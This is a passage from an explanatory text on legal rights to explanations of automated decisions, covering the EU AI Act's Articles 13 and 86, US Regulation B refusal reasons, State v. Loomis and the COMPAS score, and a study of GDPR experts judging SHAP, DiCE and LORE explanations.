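| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations |
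| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

If the bank bought its network from a software company, that company would owe the applicant nothing directly. It would instruct the bank, and the bank would explain the refusal to her. She would therefore get the company's account second-hand, from a bank that may be unable to check it. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, points out that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones.

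She can't use most of this yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to its text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the parts of the act that define these systems and contain Article 13 will apply to credit assessment and similar uses from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 formally applies already, because it is not on the list of postponed provisions and the general starting date of August 2026 did not change (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

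The AI Act's right to an explanation seems to cover no systems yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before then, unless somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. A bank could install a network in November 2027, leave its design alone, and apparently never owe its applicants an explanation under the act, though it would still owe them one under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. Public authorities are exempt only until August 2030.

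The amending law gives outside examiners more power in some cases. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office can inspect companies' premises, appoint independent experts and auditors, and order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. It can also fine a company for misleading answers. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National supervisors oversee most systems from regulated banks.

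### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for a refusal for much longer, under Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and include every factor that was a principal reason. A lender that marked someone down for the age of their car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB also thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

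The interpretation lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. They may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. At the bank that scores people as income minus twice their debts, the refused applicant did worse than the average applicant only on income. But suppose people who only just pass have an average income of £26,000 and average debts of £3,000. Her income of £30,000 is higher than theirs, so only her debts of £10,000 count against her.

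The bank could cite either her income or her debts and comply with the rule. American law therefore requires an accurate explanation but accepts that there may be more than one, and the lender chooses which to give. A letter like this also contains less than CK was entitled to, because it doesn't have to show what would have changed the result. But the applicant doesn't have to fight for it, because the lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days and either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

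On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how lenders explain their decisions, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* had warned lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their algorithm was too complex. The other circular, from 2023, dealt with lenders who relied on the tick-boxes in the official sample forms.

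The duty survives because it comes from the regulation, not the circulars. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, checked for updates in August 2026, still states that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form. If it considers only references from banks, for example, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A lender that cannot tell why its network refused someone still can't meet this standard. But the agency has withdrawn the document that explicitly applied the standard to complex algorithms, so lenders may infer that the agency is less keen to enforce it.

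A bigger change limits what applicants can do with the reasons they are given. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation. Under that test, a lender could violate the regulation without meaning to discriminate, for example by using a factor that excluded far more women than men. The main changes that Cooley lists do not affect refusal letters, so a woman whose irregular income counted against her should still be told about it. But she can no longer use this regulation to challenge the factor solely because it excludes more women than men.

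### A secret risk score in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score even though neither they nor the defendant could examine how it was calculated. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges that included fleeing from a traffic officer. COMPAS, the tool that Rudin compared with three simple rules, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated how it weighed factors as a trade secret.

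The court ruled against him. Its judges reasoned that he had seen his scores and could check the answers and public records behind them, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. They did set conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings:

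- Because of the company's secrecy, nobody can tell the court how the tool weighs its factors.
- The score rests on data about groups, so it cannot identify a particular person as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- Some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Users must keep monitoring the tool and adjusting it as populations change.

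Like Duke's "Model Facts" sheet, these warnings describe a system as a whole instead of explaining its individual outputs. But Duke's sheet reported tests on the hospital's own patients, while the Wisconsin warnings mostly listed what nobody had established about the system. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but the judge still can't tell from them whether the score in a particular case is biased.

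The requirement that the judge give independent reasons is more substantial, because Loomis could at least contest those reasons. But a judge who has already seen a "high risk" rating may read the rest of the file differently, and neither the judge nor anyone else could easily tell.

The Austrian agency and the maker of COMPAS made much the same claim of secrecy. In Europe, an authority or court must now examine the material claimed to be secret and decide what to release. In Wisconsin, the material was withheld from everyone in the courtroom. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court itself did not understand how COMPAS worked.

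### What legal experts made of the standard methods

The CJEU's ruling left national courts to decide whether a given explanation is good enough. Just before that ruling, *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked GDPR experts to judge several common explanation methods. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

The experts played the part of a bank's legal adviser. The bank had used a random forest, trained on German credit records, to refuse a customer a loan. They saw up to three kinds of explanation for the refusal, out of four:

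- a SHAP chart of which inputs mattered most to the model in general
- a SHAP chart for this customer
- two counterfactuals from DiCE, in a table
- a pair of rules from a method called LORE, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other a way to reverse it

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. One interviewee said the pictures were unclear "even [to] me, who has read a paper or two". The experts thought the general SHAP chart would not help a customer contest the refusal, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They were evenly split on whether the individual SHAP chart would help. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would let a customer contest the decision, which fits the CJEU's later suggestion.

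None of the methods clearly satisfied the interviewees that a customer could check whether the decision was lawful and fair. They judged both SHAP charts and the counterfactuals inadequate for this, and disagreed about LORE. One wrote that the counterfactuals seemed great for making a customer happy but did not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Two interviewees wanted the bank to add a justification. A customer may learn from an explanation that the length of her employment counted against her, but a lawyer also needs to know why the bank thinks it is allowed to use that factor.

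Whether the model had been right about the customer made no real difference to the experts. This makes sense, because someone a bank has correctly classed as a bad risk is still entitled to know why.

The study is too small to rank the methods, since only four people saw LORE and six saw DiCE. In the questionnaire, the experts reported no conflict between the interests of the bank and the customer, although some interviewees later saw several. Asking them to answer as the bank's adviser may have encouraged them to report none. The researchers had also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. Still, if specialists in this law struggle with a SHAP chart, a bank would find it hard to argue that the chart is the intelligible explanation the CJEU requires.

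### Whether a right to an explanation protects people

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warned that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy for harmful algorithms. They expected many explanations of machine learning to fall short of what people need to challenge a decision. They also argued that individual rights burden people who mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use them. The result could be a "transparency fallacy", in which a company complies with the law but people are no better protected, much as when they consent to privacy policies they haven't read. They saw more promise in duties that don't depend on a complaint, such as assessing a system's risks before using it, designing it to protect people, and having outsiders certify it.

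CK's case illustrates the worry. The agency's remark about "equal weighting" explained nothing, yet the city council accepted it as compliance. When the CJEU ruled, more than five years after CK won in the federal court, she still had no proper explanation. The phone contract would have cost €240 over two years, and a company can count on hardly anyone going to court over that amount.

The usual reply is that even an imperfect explanation gives people grounds for contesting a decision. One expert in the study by State and colleagues said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", and another comment was that they would know where to inquire further. A loan applicant can complain without understanding the network if she finds one thing in the letter that looks wrong, such as a debt she has already paid off. CK's case also supports this reply.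 The information she received was poor, but it showed her to be a good risk when the phone company had refused her as a bad one, and that contradiction helped persuade the Vienna court that something needed checking.

The reply works best for errors about one person. No one can detect unequal treatment of groups from a single letter, so the assessment and certification that Edwards and Veale prefer work better for that problem, as Amsterdam's tests of its welfare model showed.

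Individual complaints also help people who never complain. CK was refused over €10 a month, but the ruling governs how courts across the EU interpret the same right. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on people's behalf, so someone in her position doesn't have to bear the whole cost.
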